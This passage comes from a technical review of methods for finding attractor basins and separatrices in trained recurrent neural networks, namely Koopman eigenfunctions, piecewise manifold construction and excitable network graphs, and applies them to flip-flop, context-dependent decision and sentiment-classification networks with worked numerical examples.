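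By the same reasoning, ψ either is zero throughout an attractor's basin or grows without limit in magnitude as the state approaches the attractor. A useful ψ grows this way in both basins and is positive in one and negative in the other.

For dx/dt = x − x³, Dabholkar and Barak derive the solution with λ = 1:

ψ(x) = x/√|1 − x²|

The chain rule turns the growth condition into ψ′(x)·(x − x³) = ψ(x), and ψ(x) = x/√(1 − x²) satisfies this between −1 and 1. Its derivative is 1/(1 − x²)^(3/2), and multiplying that by x(1 − x²) gives ψ again. The function is zero at the separatrix, x = 0, and infinite at the attractors, x = ±1. It also gives travel times. Since ψ is 0.1005 at x = 0.1 and 2.065 at x = 0.9, the state takes ln(2.065/0.1005) ≈ 3.02 units of time to move from the first point to the second.

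### Fitting the function

A trained network's ψ has no formula, so Dabholkar and Barak represent it by a second, deep neural network. With many variables the condition becomes ∇ψ(x)·f(x) = λψ(x), where f(x) is the velocity of the state and ∇ψ is the gradient of ψ. They sample states and minimise the average of

[∇ψ(x)·f(x) − λψ(x)]²

This alone would not work, because a function that is zero everywhere satisfies the condition perfectly. They therefore divide the average by a second one, in which ψ is evaluated at a different, randomly chosen sample:

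[∇ψ(x)·f(x) − λψ(x̃)]²

Making ψ smaller now shrinks both averages by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The ratio is 1 for a non-zero constant ψ and 0 for an exact solution.

The calculation needs only the velocity at each sampled state, so it avoids the long simulations that make bisection slow near the boundary. The choice of λ affects how well the training converges, and the best value depends on how fast the network's state changes. It doesn't affect where the boundary is, because raising ψ to a power α multiplies λ by α and leaves the zeros in place.

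Two problems remain because many functions satisfy the condition. The product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. A function that equals 1 in one basin and 0 in the other doesn't change along trajectories, so its eigenvalue is 0. Multiplying ψ by this function gives another solution with the same λ, but one that is zero throughout the second basin and no longer marks the boundary. Dabholkar and Barak found that networks trained from different random starting weights converged to such solutions. They add a penalty, the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance, which favours functions that are positive in some places and negative in others. This discourages the false solution when there are two basins, but with three or more, ψ could still be zero in one basin while its positive and negative values balance across the others.

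The other problem appears when the network has several boundaries. Take two independent variables that both follow the equation above, and let A(x) and B(y) be their eigenfunctions. Then A(x)^μ·B(y)^(1−μ) satisfies the condition for every μ. With μ = 1 the function is A(x) alone, which is zero on the boundary x = 0 but not on the boundary y = 0. The argument about saddles doesn't apply here, because it requires ψ to be finite, and states on the line y = 0 converge to the saddles at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where A is infinite.

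To find all the boundaries, the method first bisects between pairs of attractors to get points on the separatrix. It then trains several functions on samples from clouds of different widths around these points, and combines them by a geometric mean, which is zero wherever any of them is zero. In the three-unit network that remembers two channels, two functions found one boundary each. However, the functions may all miss the boundary between two attractors if nobody has bisected between them.

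The method doesn't need a saddle point. In the oscillating system where an unstable cycle separates two stable ones, it recovered the boundary at the correct radius. The left eigenvector of a fixed point would not have helped find this boundary.

### Tests on larger networks

The largest network in the original work has 64 units and performs the one-channel flip-flop task. Dabholkar and Barak describe it as a plain recurrent network in the main text but as a gated one in an appendix. They found one boundary point by bisection and trained ψ on samples around it, which took five minutes on a machine with four graphics cards.

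A 63-dimensional boundary cannot be plotted, so the researchers checked it along random smooth curves that ran from one attractor to the other, bending through all 64 dimensions. They ran the network from 100 points on each curve to see where the outcome changed, and ψ crossed zero close to those places. This is a fair test because the curves left the line on which the researchers had found the training point. It is weaker evidence about parts of the boundary far from both attractors, because every curve began at one and ended at the other.

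They also used ψ to look for the smallest push that changes the memory. Starting near a given state x₀, an optimiser minimises

|ψ(x)| + γ|x − x₀|²

where the first term draws x to the boundary and the second keeps it close to x₀, with γ setting the balance. In the 64-unit network, the resulting push was shorter than the distance to the boundary along any of the curves or along the straight line to the other attractor. In the three-unit network, a push of a given size changed the memory when they aimed it using ψ, and a push of the same size aimed at the desired attractor failed. This is what one would expect from the difference between left and right eigenvectors, though here it applies far from any saddle. Such pushes also provide a way to test an explanation of a decision, since it predicts exactly which of them should work.

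An optimiser may stop at a point on the boundary that isn't the nearest, so the sizes of these pushes are again upper limits on the shortest distance. One should also run the network from just beyond each point it finds, to confirm that the outcome changes.

A later blog post on the method, UniReps' *Separatrix Locator*, deals with the infinite values at the attractors, which a neural network can't represent. It replaces the growth condition by

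dψ/dt = λ(ψ − ψ³)

so that ψ grows near the boundary as before but levels off at 1 or −1 at the attractors. If φ is one of the original functions, then φ/√(1 + φ²) satisfies the new condition. For dx/dt = x − x³, this turns x/√(1 − x²) into plain x between the attractors, a much easier function to fit. (The constants 1 and −1 satisfy the new condition as well, so the penalty on the mean is still needed.)

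The developers used this "squashed" version to analyse a published 668-unit network that other researchers had trained to reproduce the activity of neurons in the mouse motor cortex. They repeated the test with random curves, this time bisecting along each one, and again found close agreement. The smallest pushes they found were shorter than pushes aimed at the other attractor or at random points on the separatrix.

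### A good fit can still misplace the boundary

Dabholkar and Barak acknowledge that they have no guarantee that an accurate ψ gives an accurate boundary. For example, suppose the exact solution for dx/dt = x − x³ has mean zero and variance 4 over the sampled states. Adding 0.2 to the function everywhere raises the training ratio from 0 to only 0.04/8.04, or about 0.005, but moves the zero from 0 to about −0.196, a fifth of the way to the lower attractor. The ratio barely changes because large values near the attractors dominate it, whereas the location of the boundary depends on small values near zero.

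A low training loss isn't evidence that the boundary is correct, so the comparison with direct runs is essential. Sampling close to known boundary points should also help, because it gives the small values more weight.

### Exact pieces in networks of rectified linear units

For networks of rectified linear units, one can construct the boundary from the network's equations instead of fitting a function to it. Eisenmann and colleagues do this in their 2025 work on manifolds, using the same linear regions as their search algorithm SCYFI.

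The construction starts at a saddle that SCYFI has found. In the saddle's region, the stable manifold is exactly flat, and the stable eigenvectors span it. The procedure samples points on this flat piece and runs the network backwards from them, because every state that leads onto the manifold belongs to it. Some of these earlier states lie in neighbouring regions. Enough of them in one region determine the piece of the manifold there, and the procedure repeats from that piece until it reaches no new regions.

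A small map shows the steps:

(a, b) → (1.5a + 0.6·max(b − 1, 0), 0.5b)

The system has a saddle at (0, 0). As long as b is below 1, the boundary is the line a = 0. For b between 1 and 2, the next state has b below 1, so it lies on the boundary if its a is zero. Setting the next a, 1.5a + 0.6(b − 1), to zero gives a = −0.4(b − 1), a line that tilts to the left. For b between 2 and 4, the next state has to lie on this tilted line, which gives a steeper line that reaches a = −1.467 at b = 4.

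The boundary therefore bends at b = 2, although the map's only border between regions is at b = 1. Extending the first tilted piece would put the boundary at −1.2 instead of −1.467. The main algorithm describes the boundary in each region with a single piece, which can be flat or, if the region's dynamics spiral, curved. Its description would therefore be approximate in a case like this. Eisenmann and colleagues also provide a slower fallback that sorts the points in a region into several pieces.

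A network can be run backwards only if every state has exactly one predecessor. The chaotic unit described earlier, x(t+1) = 1.9x(t) − 3.8·max(x(t) − 0.5, 0), fails this requirement because 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.38. Its slope is 1.9 below 0.5 and −1.9 above it. With many units, the condition for a unique predecessor is that the determinants of the Jacobians in neighbouring regions have the same sign.

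Eisenmann and colleagues enforce this during training with a penalty on negative determinants. Applying the penalty to just the 1% of regions that trajectories pass through made the map almost fully invertible. This helps those who train a network in order to analyse it, but a network that someone else has already trained may not meet the condition.

Even when a state has a unique predecessor, finding it takes some trial and error, because the equations for the backward step depend on which region the predecessor was in, and that isn't known yet. The algorithm first assumes that the predecessor was in the same region as the current state, solves the equations, and checks the answer with a forward step. If the check fails, it tries the region the answer lies in, and then other regions with a few signs changed.

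### A two-choice network with 15 variables

One example is a network with 15 state variables, six of them rectified, trained on a standard model of a two-choice decision. The trained network had two attractors and a saddle between them, and the algorithm traced the saddle's stable manifold through several regions.

To measure the quality of the result, they run the network from a sampled state and record its smallest distance from the saddle, relative to its starting distance. This relative distance should be very small for states on the manifold and usually larger for others. The quality score is the share of random states with a larger relative distance than every sampled manifold state, minus the median relative distance of the manifold states. A perfect result would score 1, and the two-choice network scored 0.95.

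This is good evidence that the points they found lie on the manifold, but it doesn't show that they found all of it. A correct manifold can also score too low, because even a tiny rounding error puts a state off the manifold and then grows along the unstable direction, especially if the state takes many steps to reach the saddle.

The two attractors were about 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary. Eisenmann and colleagues conclude that this gives the two choices "about equal weight". If weight means how often the network makes each choice, the conclusion doesn't follow. The single tanh unit without input has attractors at equal distances from its separatrix at 0. If its starting points are normally distributed with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1, about 97.7% of trials start above 0 and end at the upper attractor. Conversely, with an input of 0.5 the distances are 0.22 and 1.57, yet trials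 that start symmetrically around the separatrix at −0.585 end equally often at each attractor.

Marraffa and colleagues similarly conclude that the choice in their 100-unit network depends on where the trial starts relative to the two basins, and that the input changes how wide the basins are.

The two choices may still be equally likely in the 15-variable network, for a different reason. Its training data came from a model of two identical groups of neurons that compete through shared inhibition, and both groups received the same input of 40. Exchanging the groups leaves the equations unchanged, so neither choice has an advantage if the starting states are symmetric too. That symmetry would also make the distances nearly equal. In that case, the distances suggest that the network learned the symmetry, but they give no further information about how often it makes each choice.

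The distances measure each choice's margin once the network has settled on it. Eisenmann and colleagues use them this way in a network of 25 variables fitted to recordings from a cortical neuron. Its resting state was about 1.2 from the boundary, and its spiking cycle was about 2.3 away at the cycle's lowest point, so they conclude that small disturbances affect the resting state more easily. This conclusion assumes that disturbances are about equally large in all directions. If noise is much stronger along some directions than others, one should measure the distances in units of the noise.

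### Limits of the construction

The method can trace only the manifolds of the saddles it is given, so each saddle that SCYFI misses may leave a gap in the boundary. In chaotic systems, a manifold can fold infinitely many times, in which case no finite set of flat and curved pieces can describe it.

In the worst case, each added rectified unit doubles the running time because it doubles the number of regions. Trained networks of this type tend to use far fewer regions than they have. When Eisenmann and colleagues traced the boundary only through regions that contained data, adding rectified units hardly changed the running time. This method leaves out any part of the boundary that a trial would reach only after an unusually large disturbance.

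| Method | Needs | Yields | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Two states with different outcomes | One accurate crossing on one line | Other crossings on the same line; the rest of the surface |
| Left eigenvector | A saddle and its Jacobian | The boundary's direction at the saddle, and the side of any nearby state | Curvature; boundaries of other saddles |
| Ridges of finite-time Lyapunov exponents | Many runs from a grid on a plane | A curve where the boundary cuts the plane | Everything outside the plane; slow regions can produce false ridges |
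| Basin classifier (Crabtree and colleagues) | Many labelled starting states, but no equations | A band of states around the boundary | Fine detail; sparse sampling can produce false boundaries |
| Koopman eigenfunction (Dabholkar and Barak) | The velocity at any sampled state, and some boundary points from bisection | A function that is zero on the boundary, and short pushes across it | Boundaries that no sample is near; a good fit doesn't guarantee the right location |
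| Piecewise construction (Eisenmann and colleagues) | Rectified linear units, a known saddle and an invertible map | The boundary as a set of flat and curved pieces, and distances to it | Boundaries of missed saddles; infinitely folded parts; regions left out to save time |

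## Explaining single decisions: memory switches and context-dependent choice

Attractor maps are easiest to apply to individual decisions in flip-flop networks, because each input pulse lasts only one step and the map for silent input therefore applies to almost the whole trial. Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019), in *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, turned such maps into directed graphs. Their task had two channels, and on 10% of steps a pulse of +1 or −1 arrived on one of them. The network has to handle 20 cases correctly, one for each combination of four memories and five possible inputs (four pulses and silence).

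### Memory switches as links in a graph

Every stable state is a node in the graph. A link from node A to node B has a threshold, the distance from A to the nearest state in B's basin. A push shorter than this can't switch the memory from A to B, whatever its direction. Ceni and colleagues call the nodes and links together an *excitable network attractor*, because the network rests at a node until an input pushes it along a link.

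Two unconnected tanh units with self-connections of 2 give a graph whose nodes are the four attractors at (±0.9575, ±0.9575), each linked to the other three. A push of 0.9575 changes the sign of one coordinate, but changing both takes a push of at least 1.354, because the nearest point of the opposite basin is at the origin. The flip-flop task needs only the eight links that change one sign. The other four are unwanted, since no single pulse should change both memories.

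Ceni and colleagues also designed a two-unit network with stronger self-connections and a positive connection between the units, which favours memories with equal signs. In one version, a push of 0.49 was enough to turn a mixed memory such as (+, −) into an equal one, while the reverse switch took a push of 1.39. When the connection between the units reaches about 0.47 times the strength of the self-connections, the mixed memories disappear in a saddle-node bifurcation.

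The shortest push may point in a direction that no input ever uses. They therefore define another threshold that counts only the pushes that inputs can produce, which is always at least as large. To estimate it in a trained network, they proceed as follows:

1. For each node, collect the pulses that arrived while the network was close to it, and subtract the state before each pulse from the state after it.
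2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences.
3. Place a grid of states along those directions, centred on the node.
4. Run the network from every grid point with the input off, and record where it settles.
5. For each other node, take the distance to the nearest grid point that leads there.

The trained networks were reservoir computers with 500 units. Their output fed back into the network, so training the readout also changed the effective recurrent weights. In a network that performed well, the fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, and the state stayed near this plane most of the time. But the pulses pushed the state out of the plane, and the switches took place in three dimensions. A plot of the two main directions therefore leaves out part of each switch.

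The graph explains a correct switch by where the state is after the pulse. In the two-unit design, if we ignore the weak connection between the units, a pulse u moves a unit from p to tanh(3p + 6u). A pulse of −1 moves a unit near +1 to about −0.995, which is far past the boundary and almost at its new resting point. A pulse of +1 leaves it near +1. In the 500-unit network, the unwanted links had much higher thresholds than the wanted ones, as expected if the pulses reliably change one memory at a time.

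These thresholds are rough. The grid for the 500-unit networks was a cube with edges of length 18 and 12 points along each edge. Neighbouring points were about 1.6 apart, so the grid could miss a thin part of a basin between them. The grid also included combinations of pushes that no single pulse produces, so the network may never use some of the links in the graph.

### Errors and noise

One of the 500-unit networks made a visible error around step 13,200 of a test. Its graph had six nodes instead of four. The two extra stable states gave outputs of (0.84, 0.40) and (−0.84, −0.40), and a relatively easy link led from the correct memory for (−1, −1) to the second extra state. Ceni and colleagues attribute the error to a switch along this link. In their account, the network settled in the extra state and gave an output of −0.40 where the task required −1. Later pulses still had the right effect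 because the easiest links out of the extra states led to the correct memories.

This network's two extra attractors could not be inferred from its average error, which was only about 0.001. The explanation fits the wrong output well, but it was made after the fact and covers only one error. A stronger test would be to push the state along the suspect link by slightly less and slightly more than the link's threshold, and check whether only the larger push reproduces the error.

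To compare links, they combine the threshold with the size of the basin beyond it in a measure called *effective excitability*. It equals ν/δ, where δ is the threshold and ν is the share of all grid points leaving the home basin that go to the target node. The value depends on the size of the grid, so it is only safe to compare links measured on similar grids. For the two unconnected tanh units, a square grid with edges of length 4 gives 0.44 for changing one sign and 0.11 for changing both. With edges of length 2.4, the values are 0.49 and 0.04, so the ratio grows from 4 to about 13 although the network is the same.

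Ceni and colleagues then asked whether the graph predicts how much noise a network can tolerate. They took two networks that had performed about equally well in training. One had two unwanted links and uneven excitabilities among the wanted ones, and the other had no detectable unwanted links and more even values. They added random noise to every unit at every step and measured the mean squared error:

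| Standard deviation of the noise | Network with unwanted links | Network without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| 0.08 | 0.349 | 0.072 |
| 0.14 | 0.686 | 0.348 |

At a noise level of 0.05, the two networks' errors differ by a factor of nine, though the networks performed almost equally well without noise. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a single pair of networks. The relationship may not hold in general, because the noise acts in all 500 directions, while the graph describes only the three that pulses use. A network could have wide margins in those three directions and a narrow one elsewhere.

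### A task with two signals and one answer

Evidence that lasts for much of the trial is harder to explain than a pulse that ends before the network has to settle, because it changes the map of attractors and basins while the decision forms. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) studied a task of this kind in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Monkeys watched moving dots, some red and some green, and a cue told them whether to report the main colour or the main direction of motion. The same dots could therefore require opposite answers on different trials. The researchers recorded from neurons in and around the frontal eye field, and trained a recurrent network on an artificial version of the task. They trained it by supervised learning with Hessian-free optimisation, according to *Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces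 neural dynamics*.

The artificial version has four inputs. Two carry the motion and colour signals, which are positive or negative and come with noise. The other two indicate the context, with one set to 1 and the other to 0. In the 100-unit network that Marraffa and colleagues analysed, the state follows

τ·dx/dt = −x + W·tanh(x) + Bu + noise

where B holds the input weights and τ sets the time scale. A trial starts with only the context input on. The signals then come on with average values of ±0.009, ±0.036 or ±0.15, and the output has to approach +1 or −1 according to the sign of the relevant one.

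The network uses the same weights W and input weights B in both contexts, so it isn't obvious how it can ignore a signal in one context and use it in the other.

### The line-attractor account

Mante and colleagues found a curve of slow points, or line attractor, in each context, with a stable state for each choice. Before the signals come on, the network's state approaches this curve. The signals then push the state off the curve, and the recurrent dynamics return it to the curve at a different position. Only the relevant signal produces a lasting change in position, so the position becomes a running total of the relevant evidence.

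A two-unit example shows how this selection can work. Suppose the motion signal pushes the first unit and the colour signal pushes the second. In the motion context, let each step turn a displacement (a, b) into

(a, 0.5a + 0.5b)

Displacements along the diagonal, such as (1, 1), don't change, so the diagonal is a line attractor. A motion push of (1, 0) becomes (1, 0.5), then (1, 0.75), and approaches (1, 1). A colour push of (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), then (0, 0.25), and shrinks towards (0, 0). Both signals enter the network at full strength, but only motion moves the state along the line.

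In the colour context, let the step be

(a, b) → (0.5a + 0.5b, b)

The line is the same, but the left eigenvector has changed from (1, 0) in the motion context to (0, 1) in the colour context, so now the colour push ends at (1, 1) and the motion push dies out. As at a saddle, this eigenvector's dot product with a push gives the part of the push that lasts. The context input can change the eigenvector without changing any weights, because it moves each unit to a different part of the tanh curve. A unit on a flat part of the curve passes on less of any change in its value, so its outgoing connections are effectively weaker.

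On this account, one process both selects the relevant signal and adds it up. Nothing has to filter out the irrelevant signal before it enters the network.

### Reduction to one variable

Marraffa and colleagues object that a curve of slow points is imprecise, since the analyst chooses how slow a point must be to count. They replace it with a curve that the dynamics define exactly. A state that starts on this *slow manifold* stays on it, and nearby states approach it much faster than they move along it.

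Before the signals come on, the network has a stable fixed point near its starting state. One eigenvalue there is much closer to zero than the others, so the state quickly reaches a curve and moves slowly along it to the fixed point. The paper concludes that this curve is the line attractor. The attractors for the two choices also exist at this stage, but in normal trials the state doesn't enter their basins before the signals arrive.

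Once the signals are on, the curve runs from a saddle to the two choice attractors. To get an equation for the motion along it, they measure each state's position relative to the saddle and project it onto the unstable eigenvector, which gives a single number η. They then fit two sets of polynomials to simulated trajectories. One set gives the position of the curve in the 100-dimensional space for each η, and the other gives the speed along it:

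dη/dt = a₁η + a₂η² + a₃η³ + a₄η⁴ + a₅η⁵

There is no constant term because the saddle is at η = 0. Test trajectories were on average about 0.007 from the fitted curve, and the error of the predicted trajectories was about 0.03 on a normalised scale. One variable is therefore enough to reproduce how this network settles on a choice under a constant signal, after a brief initial phase in which the state approaches the curve.

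The choice then depends on which side of the unstable point the state starts on. A positive relevant signal puts this point on the negative side of the usual starting state, so the network makes the positive choice. A negative signal does the opposite. Changing the irrelevant signal from −0.036 to 0.036 hardly affected the polynomial. When the two signals conflicted, at −0.15 and 0.15, gradually replacing one context input with the other moved the unstable point along the curve. It passed the starting state when the two context inputs were equal.

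The unstable point doesn't simply slide from one side to the other as the relevant signal changes sign. Marraffa and colleagues found four saddle-node bifurcations at signals between −0.015 and 0.020. A simpler polynomial shows the idea with two:

dη/dt = −0.25η + 1.25η³ − η⁵ + s

Without a signal (s = 0), this system has attractors at −1, 0 and 1 and unstable points at −0.5 and 0.5. As s rises, the middle attractor and the upper unstable point move together, then meet and vanish at s ≈ 0.044. At s = 0.1, only the attractors at about −0.89 and 1.05 remain, with an unstable point at −0.74 between them, so a network that was waiting at 0 moves to the upper choice. A negative signal instead merges the middle attractor with the lower unstable point, so which unstable point separates the two choices depends on the sign of the signal.

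The curve persists even though the fixed points change. Marraffa and colleagues show this by comparing how fast states approach the curve with how fast they bunch together along it. The approach is faster throughout the range of signals, so small changes to the network bend the curve without destroying it. An exact line of fixed points is much more fragile, because almost any small change to the weights leaves only a few of them.

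### A push that seems to point the wrong way

At first sight the accounts differ over what the signal does. In the line-attractor account it pushes the state along the curve, while Marraffa and colleagues treat it as a parameter that sets where the boundary lies. Their main evidence against the push is a counterexample with a relevant signal of 0.036. The input's projection onto the curve pointed towards the negative choice, but the network made the positive choice because its starting state was on the positive side of the unstable point. They conclude that the direction of the input along the curve doesn't determine the choice.

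This shows that the projection is a poor guide, but it may not count against the line-attractor account. Their fitting method computes η by projecting the state onto the slow direction, which is a right eigenvector. If they projected the input in the same way, the result includes parts of the push that soon decay. In the two-unit example, a push of (0.5, −1) in the motion context has a negative projection onto the diagonal, but the state ends on the positive side, at (0.5, 0.5), because the left eigenvector gives the second number zero weight.

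The projection may also include the context input, which was already on before the signals arrived. That input is 1, about 28 times as large as a signal of 0.036. If the projection includes it, the arrow mostly shows an input that was not pushing the state anywhere new.

There is also a general reason to doubt that the lasting part of the push could point the wrong way. In a one-variable model with a constant input, the state can't reverse direction without passing a fixed point, so a state that ends at the positive choice must have moved in the positive direction from the start. If the network was at rest when the signals came on, only the signals could have set it moving that way. The argument doesn't apply if the network was still drifting when the signals arrived. Multiplying the change in input at signal onset by the left eigenvector at the resting state would settle the question.

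### How far the accounts really differ

Near the middle of the curve, a single linear equation covers both accounts:

dη/dt = λη + k·s(t)

Here λ is the slow eigenvalue, s is the relevant signal and k is the product of the left eigenvector with that signal's input weights. If λ is zero, η adds up the signal, as on a perfect line attractor. If λ is positive and s is constant, η has an unstable point at −ks/λ, so a positive signal moves the boundary to the negative side. The same term in the equation, ks, both pushes the state and moves the boundary. An irrelevant signal has k close to zero, so it does neither. The selection by recurrent dynamics that Mante and colleagues proposed would explain why only the relevant signal moves the unstable point.

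A real disagreement remains about the size of λ compared with the length of a trial. Solving the equation up to time T shows that the choice is positive if

η(0) + k·∫ e^(−λt)·s(t) dt > 0

where the integral runs from 0 to T. With λ = 0, evidence counts equally at all times. With a positive λ, early evidence counts more. For λ = 0.1 and a trial of 10 time units, evidence at the start has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of evidence at the end. With a negative λ, as at the resting state before the signals, late evidence counts more because the effect of early evidence fades. One could measure this by adding a brief extra signal at different times in the trial and seeing how often it changes the choice.

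Another test is to push the state against the signal just before the signal comes on. With ks = 0.02, a push to −0.3 on a perfect line attractor only delays the positive choice, because the total passes zero after 15 time units. With λ = 0.1, the unstable point is at −0.2, so the same push leads to the negative choice however long the signal lasts.

Marraffa and colleagues fitted and tested the fifth-order polynomial under constant signals, so its accuracy doesn't answer these questions for real trials. Their results do show that a perfect line attractor can't describe the whole curve, because the curve has isolated fixed points. How much this matters depends on whether a trial is long enough for λ to have an effect.

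### What constant signals leave out

The basin a state starts in determines where it would end up if the signal lasted forever. With λ = 0.1 and ks = 0.02 again, a start at −0.1 is in the basin of the positive choice. But η stays negative for the first 6.9 time units, so a network that has to answer after five would make the wrong choice.

How long the signal lasts also matters, as it does for the single tanh unit. In the simple polynomial, the choice persists without a signal once the state passes 0.5. A signal of 0.1 takes about 7 time units to bring the state from 0 to 0.5, while a signal of 0.05 takes about 37, even though both produce the same arrangement of attractors.

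Weak signals may be a problem for the 100-unit network too. The weakest signals in the task, ±0.009, lie within the range where the four bifurcations occur. A middle attractor could still exist at those values, in which case a constant signal without noise might never bring the network to a choice. (In the simple polynomial, a signal of 0.03 leaves the state at about 0.13.)

Marraffa and colleagues show this limitation even more clearly in one of Driscoll and colleagues' networks, which remembers a direction using a ring of apparent fixed points. They found that the ring has only one stable and one unstable point, joined by two slow paths. Given unlimited time, every remembered direction would drift to the stable point, erasing the memory. The network works because states approach the ring about 100 times faster than they drift along it near the stable point. An explanation of its memory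 has to use the position on the ring during the trial, and the same may be true of evidence on the decision network's curve.

Marraffa and colleagues also remove noise at first, then restore it only for the period before the signals. With noise restored, the resting state becomes a moving trajectory that still attracts nearby states, and the slow curve moves with it. For the decision itself, they use the average signal. A map drawn for that average assigns the same choice to every trial that starts from the same state, so it doesn't predict how often the network errs.

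The linear equation shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that λ is 0.1, ks is 0.02, the trial starts at 0, and noise spreads the state by 0.05 over one time unit. The unstable point is then at −0.2. The weighted sum of the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05/√(2λ) ≈ 0.112, so the network makes the wrong choice on about 4% of long trials. If the signal is a quarter as strong, the unstable point is at −0.05 and the error rate is about 33%. In both cases, the average signal puts the starting state on the correct side of the unstable point.

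### Different accounts at different times

The line-attractor account and the two-basin account can both hold within one trial. The first is a reasonable description of the early part, and the second describes the commitment that follows. When the signal in the simple polynomial is 0.1, the speed stays between 0.056 and 0.1 until the state reaches 0.5, so the state rises roughly in proportion to time, as in an imperfect running total. Beyond that point the state accelerates toward the upper attractor, reaching a speed of about 0.21 before it slows to a stop. Late evidence then has little effect unless it's strong enough to bring the state back.

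Recordings from monkeys also suggest that the dynamics change during a trial. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found an early phase in which activity accumulated linearly, followed by one in which it rotated. A one-variable model can't rotate, so the polynomial would need at least one more variable to describe the later phase. (The 100-unit network had no need to reproduce it, since its training covered only the task.)

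The recordings do not establish how the brain selects the relevant signal. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani fitted linear models to neural activity recorded from monkeys (*Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, 2024). Two kinds of model performed equally well. In one, the recurrent dynamics changed with context, much as in the trained network, and in the other, context slightly changed the inputs. Both kinds fitted the activity well within each context. Since a linear model can't have two separate attractors, the activity they described gives no direct evidence of a boundary between two basins.

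## Text classifiers that accumulate evidence along a line

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) reports that most networks trained to judge whether a review is favourable store a running total of the evidence as a position along a line. The answer depends on where the state is when the text ends. Although this task is also a choice between two answers, these networks do not have a separate attractor for each.

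### How words move the state

The researchers trained LSTMs, two other gated networks (GRUs and UGRNNs) and plain recurrent networks on three datasets: 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews and 11,855 sentences from other film reviews. Each word enters the network as a vector. For the frozen-input map, they held the input at the zero vector, which was very close to the average word vector.

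The main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. A search for points with very low q found about 500 slow points along a curve. The curve's main direction matched the readout weights, so moving along the curve changes the output. When the researchers started the network from states it had visited while processing reviews and gave it no input, the state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

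At each slow point, one eigenvalue was very close to 1. Its relaxation time was about 1,000 words, compared with about 100 for the next two and less for the rest. Over the roughly 175 words of an average Yelp review, the slowest direction retains e^(−0.175), or about 84%, of a displacement, so the first word counts nearly as much as the last. The next two directions retain about 17%.

The product of the left eigenvector with a word's immediate effect on the network's state gives the part of that effect that lasts, as it does for the line attractor in the context-dependent task. At slow points all along the curve, this product was positive for words such as "amazing", negative for words such as "horrible", and close to zero for neutral words, so the network is roughly counting positive and negative words.

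The linearised network, which uses the Jacobians at the nearest slow point, predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, so it is good evidence of what a single word does. But these errors accumulated over a whole review, and the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A linear network trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear accumulation is enough for most of the performance.

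Accuracy figures also suggest that counting does most of the work. A *bag-of-words* classifier, which ignores word order, was right on 93.4% of Yelp reviews, against 95.0% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On the IMDB reviews it beat all four kinds of network. (The plain network trained on Yelp was an exception to the general pattern. Its state oscillated, and it did slightly worse than the bag of words.)

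Counting positive and negative words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) reports that shuffling the words of each review lowered a GRU's accuracy by about 4%. Words like "not" and "extremely" push the state off the line, to places where the network responds differently to the words that follow, and the state returns over 5 to 10 steps. In the middle of a phrase, the position on the line therefore doesn't fully describe what the network has stored. Adding these modifier effects to a bag-of-words model recovered more than 90% of the GRU's advantage over it.

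### Why the threshold is not a separatrix

The readout computes w·h + b from the final state h, and the verdict is favourable if the result is positive. The threshold is the flat surface where the result is zero. It depends only on the readout, which doesn't affect how the state moves, so changing b moves the threshold and can reverse verdicts without changing any trajectory. A separatrix, by contrast, depends only on the update map, so changing the readout can't move it.

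An idealised accumulator makes the difference clear:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

Let u be 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for a neutral one, and let the verdict be the sign of the state x. If only neutral words follow, a state of 0.1 on the line stays at 0.1, whereas in the single tanh unit with self-connection 2 it converges to 0.9575.

Suppose both systems start at 0 and read ten positive words followed by three negative ones. The accumulator ends at 7, which is clearly positive. The tanh unit reaches about 0.995 after three positive words and hardly moves during the next seven, so its state records that positive words outnumber negative ones but not by how many. The three negative words then take it to 0.76, 0.47 and −0.05, which is in the lower basin, so it ends up negative.

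An accumulator gives a wrong verdict when the words' contributions add up to the wrong sign. The state does not have to cross a boundary between basins. When a review ends just above the threshold, the decision is narrow, but the state is as stable as any other on the line.

### Three classes by hand

With more than two classes, a network needs more than one number to track the evidence. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues studied this case in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020), using a toy language with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. The correct class is the one whose evidence word appears most often.

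A text with two sports words and one business word has counts (2, 1, 0) for the classes sports, business and science. The network's last layer is a *softmax*, which turns scores s₁, s₂ and s₃ into probabilities by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of all three. If the scores equal the counts, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One more word of each class changes the counts to (3, 2, 1), but the probabilities stay the same because each e^(sᵢ) and their sum are all multiplied by e. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the counts, which two numbers are enough to store.

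Subtracting the average from the scores removes the part that doesn't matter. A sports word, (1, 0, 0), becomes (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and the other two words change in the same way. These three vectors lie in a plane, have equal lengths and are 120° apart. Scaled to length 1, they can be drawn as

- sports: (0, 1)
- business: (−0.866, −0.5)
- science: (0.866, −0.5)

Two sports words and one business word move the state from the origin to (−0.866, 1.5). If the readout uses the same three directions, their dot products with this position give scores of 1.5 for sports, 0 for business and −1.5 for science. Each difference of one in word count produces a difference of 1.5 in score. A second business word moves the state to (−1.732, 1), where sports and business tie at 1, and a third makes business the winner. Adding one word of each class returns the state to where it was.

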